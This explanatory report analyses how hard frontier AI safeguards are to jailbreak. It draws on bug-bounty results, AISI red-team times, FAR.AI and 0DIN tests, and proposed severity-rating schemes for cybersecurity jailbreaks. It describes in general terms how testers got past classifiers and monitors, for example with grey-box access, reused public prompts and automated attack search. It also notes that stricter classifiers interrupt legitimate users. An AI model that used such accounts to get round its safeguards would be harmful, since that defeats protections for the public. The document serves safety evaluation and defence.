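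Some of the attacks also made the model less capable, an effect called the "jailbreak tax". Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

The researchers had people attack four systems, each with eight target questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions in half as much detail as it would without safeguards.

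| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None in the bounty |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None |

The production version, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses the model's internal signals to check every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a second classifier. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break it, and the one high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of queries. So unlike the 2025 prototype, it doesn't depend on refusing a large share of ordinary users' queries to get its result.

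This is good evidence that universal jailbreaks had become hard for the participants to find, but weaker evidence that the production version was better than the other three. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from 0.025 to 5.6, so the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which is above the rate for the older design. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, though attackers learn as they go. Anthropic also changed the contest for the last two systems by replacing four of the questions, giving participants the old ones to practise on, and raising the top reward to $35,000.

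According to the footnotes, expert attackers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that turns up nothing therefore shows what its participants could do under its rules, and better-equipped people may do more. Cunningham and colleagues mention no such success against the production version. They thank AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking "various versions" of the system but don't say whether the production version was one of them.

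The private bounty of 2025 ended with no universal jailbreaks, although the public found one within days of the start of its follow-up. CNAS therefore wrongly describes the January result as the first time Anthropic's method had achieved zero universal jailbreaks.

### Whether AISI had a universal jailbreak for Fable 5

Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic gave AISI the final version of the model's cybersecurity safeguards to attack. CNAS reports that AISI quickly got past them, which seems to contradict Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

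According to AISI's statement, which Anthropic printed in the system card, AISI found a technique within a few hours that got answers to single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the technique sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task. AISI could not yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably, and was still modifying the attack when the model came out. CNAS's summary is accurate but doesn't mention that the technique worked only sometimes on tasks with several steps, or that it couldn't reliably get the model to complete long ones.

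AISI had not shown a universal jailbreak by the system card's definition, because it hadn't unblocked most cyber tasks. It probably hadn't shown one by its own definition either, which is about completing harmful processes, and it doesn't use the word "universal" in the statement. Whether the jailbreak was universal by CNAS's definition depends on how many different questions the single-turn technique worked on, which AISI doesn't say. If it worked on most of them, the jailbreak was broad but limited to single-turn exchanges.

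"No universal jailbreak" was an easier claim for Anthropic to defend in June than in January, because attackers had to do more to disprove it. In the January test, an attack could qualify by answering eight separate questions in enough detail, and AISI's single-turn technique might well have passed a similar test on cybersecurity. For Fable 5, Anthropic asked attackers to complete whole tasks. The change makes sense, since a model that breaks into systems by itself is more dangerous than one that explains how.

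AISI also warned that these times do not measure how Fable 5's safeguards compare with those of other models, because it had a short testing window and spent part of it adapting its methods to long tasks. Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI partly succeeded after two or three days, which comes close to contradicting that expectation but does not clearly do so.

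The other evidence behind Anthropic's claim is weaker than it first appears. SecurityWeek reported at launch that an external bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak. The system card shows that those hours, and about 100,000 attempts, went into a public contest against Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. That contest produced two task-specific jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks. None of the 2,000 submissions to the private contest against Fable 5 itself succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that participants in both contests could not rewind a conversation after a block or use the API, which ruled out heavily automated attacks.

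A firm called Trajectory Labs got further, using Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser after five days spent adapting an attack it had developed against an earlier version. Its jailbreaks for several simpler tasks didn't carry over to other tasks. The Firefox technique wasn't known to work on much else, whereas AISI's early technique got answers to questions in several areas but worked poorly on long tasks. Trajectory Labs spent roughly another five days on an automated method that AISI had published in February and found no universal jailbreak with it.

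AISI's statement was interim. When Anthropic repeated its claim on 30 June, it added that expert researchers were still attacking the model, but it didn't report the result of AISI's modified attack. AISI's statement and Anthropic's claim were compatible on the day Fable 5 was released, but whether they still were three weeks later depends on that result.

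## Are safeguards becoming harder to break?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one leading AI system, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. These times are better evidence of a safeguard's durability (how long and against how much effort it keeps working) than the date of a launch-week post. Together with other groups' tests, they suggest that a few companies have made their models much harder to break with known techniques. Progress against experts who invent new techniques is less clear, and some widely used models show almost no progress against either known or new techniques.

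### Five measures of durability

The most direct measure is how many hours an expert needs to find a first universal jailbreak. That number depends on who the expert is and how much the developer reveals about its defences. Testers also tend to report only one result per model, so luck strongly affects the measurement.

Cost per working attack is what an attacker must spend on queries and computing before an attack succeeds. A program can run thousands of attacks on several models under identical conditions, which makes comparisons fairer. But the results cover only the kinds of attack the program can produce.

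Time to patch is the time between the first report of a jailbreak and a working fix. A flaw that takes an expert 100 hours to find but goes unfixed for six months may do more harm than one that takes ten hours to find and is fixed the next day. Companies know these times but rarely publish them.

A patch also has to work against slightly changed versions of the attack. To test this, a developer can give the patched system back to the people who broke it and record how long they take to break it again with a variant.

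The easiest test is to try old jailbreaks on a new model. The results are little evidence of whether experts could break its safeguards, but most would-be attackers aren't experts and will start by copying what they find online.

The date of the first public jailbreak claim measures none of these. It doesn't show how many hours or dollars anyone spent, and it usually comes before any patch. It also doesn't show that an old technique works on a new model, unless the claimant names the technique.

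### AISI's times, from minutes to hours

AISI has the longest public record of expert attacks on leading models. It found a universal jailbreak for every system covered by its 2025 trends report. The table shows results for the two systems compared in that report, along with AISI's later results for two OpenAI models.

| System | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
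| Unnamed system, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | About 10 minutes | A publicly known attack worked |
| Unnamed system, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | The testers had to invent an attack |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 6 hours | Worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Often "within hours", in every round of testing | The testers could see inside the safeguards |

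The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is roughly fortyfold, but it comes from one attack on each system. If the two systems had been equally hard to break, and an expert had the same chance of success in every minute, one attack would still have taken at least 42 times as long as the other about 5% of the time. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though AISI offers the pair as an example of progress, not as a random sample. AISI doesn't say whether the same company built both systems.

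Much of the difference is probably because the public attack worked on the older system, which left the testers little to do. For the newer system, the testers had to devise an original attack, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to do the same. The newer system is therefore better protected against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet. It is much less protected against anyone who obtains the testers' finished attack, because using a jailbreak takes far less work than inventing one.

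The difference between seven hours and GPT-5.5's six is weak evidence of a decline, because it could easily be luck and the subjects were different. The model that Davies described in his December 2025 talk took AISI only about ten minutes to jailbreak on requests outside biology. He doesn't say whether those requests included cybersecurity, but if they did, GPT-5.5's six hours would be a large improvement in that subject.

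The GPT-5.5 jailbreak was also serious. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak produced prohibited content for all of OpenAI's test requests, including those in which the model worked as an agent over several turns. OpenAI has since changed the system, so the six-hour figure applies to the earlier version. The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from properly testing the changes.

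The result for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI strengthened the system in response. AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and did not seem to reduce its performance on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate weaknesses in its own product.

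Sol's results contrast with those from AISI's short test of Fable 5, which had not produced a reliable jailbreak for long tasks by launch. However, AISI warned against comparing that test with others.

Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". One difficulty is that his team's attacks improve along with the models. Automated attack search has also made jailbreaks easier to find. If AISI needed six hours to break a model in both 2025 and 2026, the safeguards would have improved enough to offset its better attacks, and an attacker whose methods had not improved would find the newer model harder to break. Safeguards can therefore be improving even when attack times stay the same, although the people that governments worry about most are probably learning too.

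AISI ran a more recent test with the safeguards switched off, so it doesn't extend the series. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

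The test measures capability, but its results affect how to interpret the jailbreak times in the table. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. A six-hour jailbreak of a model that can do this would be far more useful to a criminal than a six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5. Safeguards therefore have to get harder to break as models become more capable, just to keep the danger from misuse constant.

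### OpenAI's reply about access

OpenAI points out that AISI's testers had information that real attackers wouldn't get. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the monitor that decides whether to block an answer, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Security researchers call this grey-box access, because the tester sees only some of the system's inner workings.

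Such access can save an attacker a lot of work. Suppose a request must pass three checks, and the attacker has ten possible disguises for each check, only one of which works. An attacker who sees the result of each check can get past them one at a time, in at most 30 attempts. An attacker who sees only whether the whole request succeeded may have to try all 1,000 combinations. Each failure also leaves a record, so the attacker without inside access is more likely to lose the account before finishing.

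Real attackers get some indication of which safeguard stopped them, because a refusal written by the model looks different from an answer that stops partway through. They can also take months over an attack, whereas AISI has to fit its work around a launch.

OpenAI's reply is therefore a good reason not to treat "within hours" as an estimate of how long a criminal would need. It also makes comparisons with earlier models doubtful, since OpenAI says the similar access it gave private testing firms for this launch was unprecedented. But inside access only helps someone find a jailbreak. The prompt should then work just as well for a person who has never seen the monitor's reasoning, at least until OpenAI blocks it. The reply also does not undermine AISI's most important finding, that there was still another universal jailbreak to find after every round of repairs.

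OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search for jailbreaks with automated attacks, equivalent to one chip running for about 80 years. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test called CyberGym when given the best universal jailbreak from this search, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the same jailbreak let the model complete 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI made further changes. AISI's experts still found other ways past the safeguards, so even this large automated search missed important weaknesses.

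FAR.AI's search is at the other end of the range. It used known techniques and found no universal jailbreak for Sol. A skilled outsider who could invent new techniques would probably do better than FAR.AI and worse than AISI's testers, who could see the defences. Nobody has published a good measurement of how long that person would take.

### Old jailbreaks on new Claude models

The number of jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue that work on Claude models fell from 130 for Opus 4.7 to 91 for Opus 4.8 (down 30%), and then to 11 for Fable 5 (down another 88%).

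0DIN sells jailbreak testing, so it benefits if customers believe that every new model can still be jailbroken, and its post on Fable 5 recommends its own jailbreak scanner. The downward trend is less helpful to that business, which makes it somewhat more believable. But 0DIN doesn't say how many jailbreaks are in the catalogue, which subjects they cover or what counts as working.

The June suspension cut short 0DIN's testing of Fable 5, but the firm says it "got our run in" beforehand, so it may have tried the whole catalogue and missed only the newer techniques that its researchers would have contributed later. If the run was incomplete, the true number of working jailbreaks for Fable 5 would be higher than 11, but it is unlikely to be as high as the 91 for Opus 4.8. Assuming the working jailbreaks were spread evenly through the catalogue, 0DIN would have to have tried only about 12% of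 it to find 11 out of 91.

A catalogue like this also tends to make newer models look harder to break. Jailbreaks are normally added because they worked on a model available at the time, and developers can then train the next model to resist them. Some of the decline would therefore happen even if new techniques were still as easy to invent. To show whether inventing them has become harder, 0DIN could report how many hours its researchers spend on each new model before they find a jailbreak that isn't in the catalogue.

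The number of working jailbreaks is also a poor measure of danger, because an attacker needs only one. If any of the 11 is a universal jailbreak for a dangerous subject, Fable 5 is little safer in that subject than a model with 91, at least against someone who knows which one to use. If all 11 are narrow tricks for mild subjects, the count understates the improvement. The decline does show that an old jailbreak copied from the internet had become much less likely to work on a new Claude model.

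### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed no such improvement. The researchers asked the model for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused every request made in plain words, but when they added a jailbreak, the success rate in each subject was between 98% and 100% (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, *Security Stress Test*, 2026).

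They tried three simple attacks. One was a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It took about 15 minutes of work and succeeded every time without changes. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes and each worked 99.6% of the time, so the extra effort did not raise the success rate. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so it is unlikely that most of these successes produced useless answers.

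DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have scored perfectly on a test that used only plain requests. Refusal rates on such a test measure how the model responds to people who don't try to get around its safeguards, and give a buyer almost no information about how hard those safeguards are to break.

The reused jailbreak also shows that DeepSeek went a full model generation without blocking a technique that anyone could read about online. The company either didn't try or didn't succeed. Struppek and colleagues attacked the model through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could still add a classifier to block the technique, but the jailbreak will keep working on downloaded copies.

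An earlier DeepSeek model did just as badly. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1 and that all 50 worked, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 93% to 100% for the success rate. The two studies used different prompts, so comparing them can't reveal a small change, but it does rule out a large improvement in DeepSeek's robustness to public jailbreaks between early 2025 and May 2026.

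The fifteen minutes needed to break a 2026 model is also close to the ten minutes AISI needed for the weaker system in its pair. A person who wanted dangerous help in May 2026 could therefore choose a recent, capable model that was about as easy to break as a leading model had been at least a year earlier.

### Differences between companies and subjects

The same unevenness appears among models that people can use only through their developers' services. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release, describes the method behind FAR.AI's cost estimates. The researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques, built a tool to combine them, and then ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models.

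| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal jailbreaks from 1.8% to 46%. A random search therefore makes that model look much harder to break than it would be for a knowledgeable attacker. On Fable 5 and Sol, even the expert-guided attacks failed, though they drew on the same public techniques.

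The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tool. They cover only one moment in July 2026, so they can't show whether any of the companies was improving. FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it will keep testing new models as they come out. If it keeps the original attacks and adds new ones, the leaderboard could become one of the better records of how well safeguards hold up over time.

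AISI found large differences between companies too. Davies said his team took about 30 minutes to break some of the latest models and about five hours to break others. According to the published summary of his talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

More capable models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition it ran with the testing firm Gray Swan. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes most of the progress in safeguards to the effort companies put into building and testing them. That would explain how DeepSeek could release a much more capable model with the same weakness as its predecessor.

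Companies also put more of that effort into some subjects than others. The fortyfold rise in AISI's report concerns biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, and AISI saw much less progress elsewhere. AISI suggests that a subject is easier to defend when few people have innocent reasons to ask about it. Hardly anyone needs instructions for a biological weapon, so a classifier can block many such requests without annoying customers, but blocking questions about security flaws would annoy the programmers who ask them every day.

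OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 fit this explanation. On deliberately difficult test examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biological material but only 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity material. It missed nearly four times as large a share of the cybersecurity material. One set of examples may be harder than the other, and the rates for ordinary traffic would be different.

Safeguards can be uneven even within one subject. AISI found that some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak but resisted others in the same category. An average for "biology" or "cybersecurity" can hide such gaps.

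### What a patch proves

When a company says it has fixed a jailbreak, it usually means that the reported technique no longer works. Anthropic's 99% figure for its June repair of Fable 5 and OpenAI's reduction of its own best attack's success rate from 10% to zero both measure protection against a known attack. These results are useful because most people will try a technique that has already spread. But the developer knew exactly what to block, and a system that recognises one attack perfectly may still be just as vulnerable to others.

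The rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence, because AISI looked for new jailbreaks after each set of repairs and found them every time. OpenAI worked on blocking the jailbreaks that AISI had reported by launch, but according to the system card, AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. This is a fairly strong sign that the repairs addressed individual attacks without removing the underlying weakness.

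OpenAI says it used both kinds of test on Astra, checking whether jailbreaks from earlier testing periods were still blocked and running a new round of attacks with its latest internal methods. A model could pass the check on old jailbreaks because OpenAI had trained it on them. The new attacks are a better test of durability, though their value depends on how much they differ from the old ones.

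A developer could estimate how many jailbreaks remain by comparing what independent testers find. Suppose two teams each find ten jailbreaks, with five in common. If all the jailbreaks are equally easy to find, the total is about 10 × 10 / 5, or 20. The teams have found 15 different ones between them, so about five remain after the developer patches those. If the teams had only one in common, the estimated total would be 100, with about 81 still to find.

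Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. It would probably underestimate the number of jailbreaks, since both teams are likely to find the easy ones and miss the hard ones. It would still be more informative than a developer's announcement that it had fixed every known problem, which would be true whether five or 81 jailbreaks remained.

Information about how long patches take is also scarce. Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a classifier against the Amazon technique, with Fable 5 offline for most of that time. OpenAI says it fixed everything that four private testing firms found in GPT-5.6 during more than a month of testing before launch, but it doesn't say how long each fix took. Those fixes also came before the public could use the model, whereas a jailbreak discovered after launch leaves users exposed until the company hears about it, reproduces it and changes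 the system.

A company can make almost any safeguard harder to break by blocking more requests. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations about cybersecurity are malicious. One classifier catches 80 of them and interrupts 0.1% of the legitimate conversations, or about 1,000. A stricter replacement catches 95 and interrupts 1%, or about 10,000. The change stops 15 more malicious conversations and disrupts about 9,000 more legitimate ones. That may be worth it if the attackers could do great damage, but a report that mentioned only the rise from 80 to 95 would omit the added disruption, which is most of what users noticed.

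OpenAI says that its cybersecurity safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. That doesn't mean Sol is ten times harder to jailbreak, because "potentially harmful" activity includes many harmless requests. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards create friction for ordinary users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. When it launched Astra, it expected more friction than it wanted and warned users that the checks might interrupt long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

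Developers sometimes make a model less likely to refuse. With the outer safeguards switched off, GPT-5.5 answered 91.7% of harmless biology requests in one of OpenAI's tests, and Sol answered 98.9%. On the most severe harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for Sol. OpenAI's classifiers may catch the additional unsafe answers. Judging whether Sol is harder to break than GPT-5.5 therefore requires results for the complete system, including how often it refuses harmless biology questions.

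## Rating severity, and who should do the judging

A developer that learns of a new jailbreak has to decide how fast to fix it, whom to warn and whether to take the model offline. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government made those decisions about Fable 5 without an agreed way to rate its jailbreak's severity. The industry has since produced two proposals for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anthropic published its Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft in July, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November.

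### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic proposes five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). It intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so the step from 3 to 4 is much larger than the step from 1 to 2. The rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far one successful use takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, such as vulnerability scanners and public exploit kits. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
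- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique in the first place.

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that only a highly skilled prompter can use may still produce work that impresses professional hackers. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model reports ten flaws and only one is real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify the real one.

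If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the rater adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. People can then raise that level but not lower it. Anthropic says they might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak produced something alarming in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, if the company has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or if the jailbreak is much more dangerous when combined with another unfixed one. The rule against lowering a level should make it harder for a company to argue a rating down once it sees the result, though the company can still be lenient when it assigns the four scores.

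Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of systems that nobody knew to defend. SecurityBrief New Zealand summarises this as a major increase in attacker value. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero and the rating falls to CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

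The 2021 case also shows why people need to be able to raise a rating. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth, even though the flaw was one of the most serious in years. This case fits Anthropic's first reason for raising a level almost exactly.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. According to Ferreira, the Forum's framework is "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft, though he has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. It also has four axes, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The severity and likelihood scores add up to a final rating from low to critical.

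A jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond existing models and tools, and 3 if the jailbroken model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could without safeguards. It scores 0 for scope if the technique works for only one action or target and nobody can adapt it, and 3 if the technique works without a redesign in at least two unrelated areas, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. The deployment score rises from jailbreaks that a knowledgeable person must steer throughout to those that a beginner can use to automate an attack. The discovery score rises from techniques that require a lot of computing power or privileged access to find to those that anyone can look up.

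Ferreira reports that the Forum treats capability gain as the most important axis, which sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. His example is flooding a website with traffic until it fails. Criminals can already buy this as a service, so a jailbreak that gets a model to do it adds nothing unless the attack is better than the ones on sale. The Forum adds that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but that ordinary measures, such as the platform's own policies, should deal with it.

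The Forum calls the framework Version 1.0 and set 21 December 2026 as the deadline for comments. It advises people not to rely on the framework in the meantime, and Kumari reports that the Forum still plans to test it on different jailbreaks. If a company cites a Forum rating during that period to dismiss a launch-week claim, a reporter should treat the rating as provisional.

### An invented jailbreak under both schemes

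Suppose a hacker posts a short prompt that gets past all of a new model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anyone can paste it in, and it works the first time, both for finding software flaws and writing malware. A free model without safeguards already does both almost as well, so the prompt saves beginners a little time and doesn't help experts. The table shows how a rater might reasonably score this jailbreak.

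| Axis | Anthropic's draft | Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 out of 4, since it barely helps beginners and doesn't help experts | 1 out of 3, compared with the free model |
| Breadth, or scope | High, since it works for many kinds of attack | 3, since it covers two unrelated areas |
| Ease of weaponization, or deployment | High, since it works at once and takes no skill | 3, if a beginner can automate an attack with it |
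| Discoverability, or discovery | Full marks, since it is public | 3, since anyone can look it up |

The Forum's four scores add up to 10 out of 12, but the low capability gain should cap the final rating. Ferreira doesn't give the exact rule, so it isn't clear at what level. In Anthropic's draft, capability gain limits the other axes only when it is zero. Here it is 1, so the three high scores count in full, and nobody may lower the result afterwards. Anthropic's draft would probably rate this jailbreak as more serious than the Forum's framework would.

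Suppose a specialist spends months on a different technique, which gets the model to write one expert-level exploit for one flaw, and tells only the developer. Under Anthropic's draft, this technique scores 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 0 for discoverability and probably little for weaponization. Unless the other axes carry very little weight, it rates below the public prompt, and someone would have to use discretion to raise its rating. Under the Forum's framework, the high capability gain should keep the rating up automatically.

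Anthropic's method is defensible. When each point stands for a multiple of the risk, adding points is equivalent to multiplying risks, and a weak tool that a million people have can do more damage than a strong one that only one person has. The Forum's method seems better suited to rare catastrophes, which one capable attacker is enough to cause. A developer could use both methods and quickly fix both the public prompt, because it is spreading, and the secret technique, because of what it can do.

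CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposed a third set of axes on 26 June, before either industry scheme came out. Universality is how many requests the jailbreak works on. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting content is, and capabilities that are already available rate low. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. CNAS counts a published prompt as more diffuse than a published description of a technique, because readers can use the prompt without having to work out how to apply the technique.

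CNAS's remaining axis, depth (whether a jailbreak works only for single questions or also for long tasks), has no direct counterpart in the industry schemes. It would have helped describe AISI's early attack on Fable 5, which worked well for single questions but only sometimes for longer tasks. CNAS's axes also apply to any subject, including biology. But CNAS provides no scores and no rule for combining the axes, so two officials could agree on every axis and still disagree about what to do.

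### What the baseline does to a rating

Both industry schemes compare the jailbroken model with whatever else is available at the time. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that companies might resolve by harmonising their practices. The comparison is central to a rating under the November framework, but it is still difficult to make.

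A moving baseline is useful for deciding how much good a repair would do, but it is a misleading measure of how much danger people are in. If a company releases a powerful model with almost no safeguards, attackers have more help than before, yet jailbreaks of every other company's models are rated less severe because they add less to what attackers can already get. FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 found gaps of this kind between the safeguards of leading models.

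Ratings from different dates also aren't comparable. A fall from CJS-3 to CJS-1 over six months might mean that safeguards improved, or only that other models caught up. Anyone who publishes a rating should therefore give its date and name the tools in the comparison.

The score also depends on whether the rater counts other models that attackers would have to jailbreak too. Suppose one technique works on the best models of five companies, and no other tool matches those models. If the rater treats the other four jailbroken models as available tools when scoring the technique on each model, it adds nothing and scores zero all five times. That would be absurd, because attackers would have none of this help without the technique. Anthropic's draft refers to "publicly deployed resources" and "widely available" models, which leaves unclear whether jailbroken models count. Ferreira summarizes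 the Forum's rule as a comparison with what existing models can do "right off the bat", which suggests that the rater should leave out anything that needs a jailbreak.

The security firm 0DIN has a scoring system that deals with this case differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

where the first three terms are the shares of tested companies, models and subjects that the technique works on, and fidelity is a measure of the quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a technique that affects 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95 out of 10. A technique that works on every company's models gets a higher score, as seems sensible. But the formula has no term for capability gain, so a jailbreak could get 10 for answers that anyone can find in a library.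 A news story that quotes "9 out of 10 for severity" needs to say which system the number comes from.

### Whether two raters would agree

Anthropic's draft reports no test of whether different people give the same jailbreak the same score. Even fairly reliable raters would often differ. Suppose two raters match on each axis 80% of the time and are otherwise one point apart, equally often in either direction. If their disagreements on different axes are unrelated, they match on all four axes 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and their totals match 49% of the time. Converting totals into levels would hide some of these differences, but the raters could still assign different levels to a jailbreak near a boundary, and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below it.

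Some of the definitions could lead to larger disagreements. Anthropic gives full marks for discoverability to a technique so easy to find that it "might as well be public", and 0 to one that takes months of specialist work "and/or" that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to repair some code, an easy idea to have, and reported the result privately. One rater could give the technique full marks and another 0, and the draft's wording would support either score. The Forum's discovery axis, as Ferreira describes it, avoids part of this problem because it concerns how hard a technique is to find, not whether the person who found it keeps it confidential.

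The Forum's scale for capability gain has a similar problem. The bottom of the scale compares the jailbroken model with other tools, while the top compares it with the same model without safeguards. The invented public prompt removes the safeguards completely, which fits the description of a 3, but a free model does nearly as well, which suggests a 1. A rater who chose 3 would give the prompt 12 out of 12.

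A rater must also decide whether to score what the jailbreak has produced so far or what it could produce. In Anthropic's comparison tests, much weaker models could reproduce the Amazon results, which would mean zero capability gain and a rating of CJS-0. An official worried about harder targets would want to rate the technique's potential, which those tests didn't measure. Even with Anthropic's scale in June, the two sides could still have disagreed, though they might have realized sooner that their dispute was about capability gain and not about whether the bypass worked.

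The Forum could test how well raters agree fairly easily. It could give the same twenty jailbreak reports to raters from several companies, governments and universities, without saying whose model each report concerned, and publish how much their scores differed. It would be especially useful to know whether employees rate jailbreaks of their own company's models more leniently than outsiders do.

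### What the schemes leave out

Both industry schemes cover only cybersecurity, so the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI, which produced guidance on a chemical weapon, would have no rating under either. Cybersecurity is probably the easiest subject to rate. Raters can run an exploit on a test system and see whether it works, and they can give the same task to a scanner or a weaker model. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test on instructions for a biological weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to extend severity rating to other catastrophic risks, drawing on standards such as BioTIER where they exist.

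The schemes also don't record where people use the model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares them with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave the software industry a common language, but many organisations then decided what to fix first by score alone. The scores didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker could reach the affected machine. The blog cites research that found prioritising by score alone was no better than fixing flaws at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS scores.

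Resilient Cyber argues that a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot and the same jailbreak of a model that controls a company's servers are completely different risks. This is true, and a good reason for companies that use AI to do their own assessment. It is a weaker objection to a scheme for rating public jailbreaks of Claude or ChatGPT, because the attacker there usually has an ordinary account and wants help attacking something else. Evidence of real use would improve such a scheme more. A jailbreak that criminals are already using should take priority over one that exists only in a researcher's report, even if their scores are the same.

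### Developers as judges of their own products

A developer has good reasons to make the first assessment, since it can see the usage logs, run the same request on a version of the model without safeguards, and test a repair within hours. But it also has a strong interest in the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that companies like to boast about how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing.

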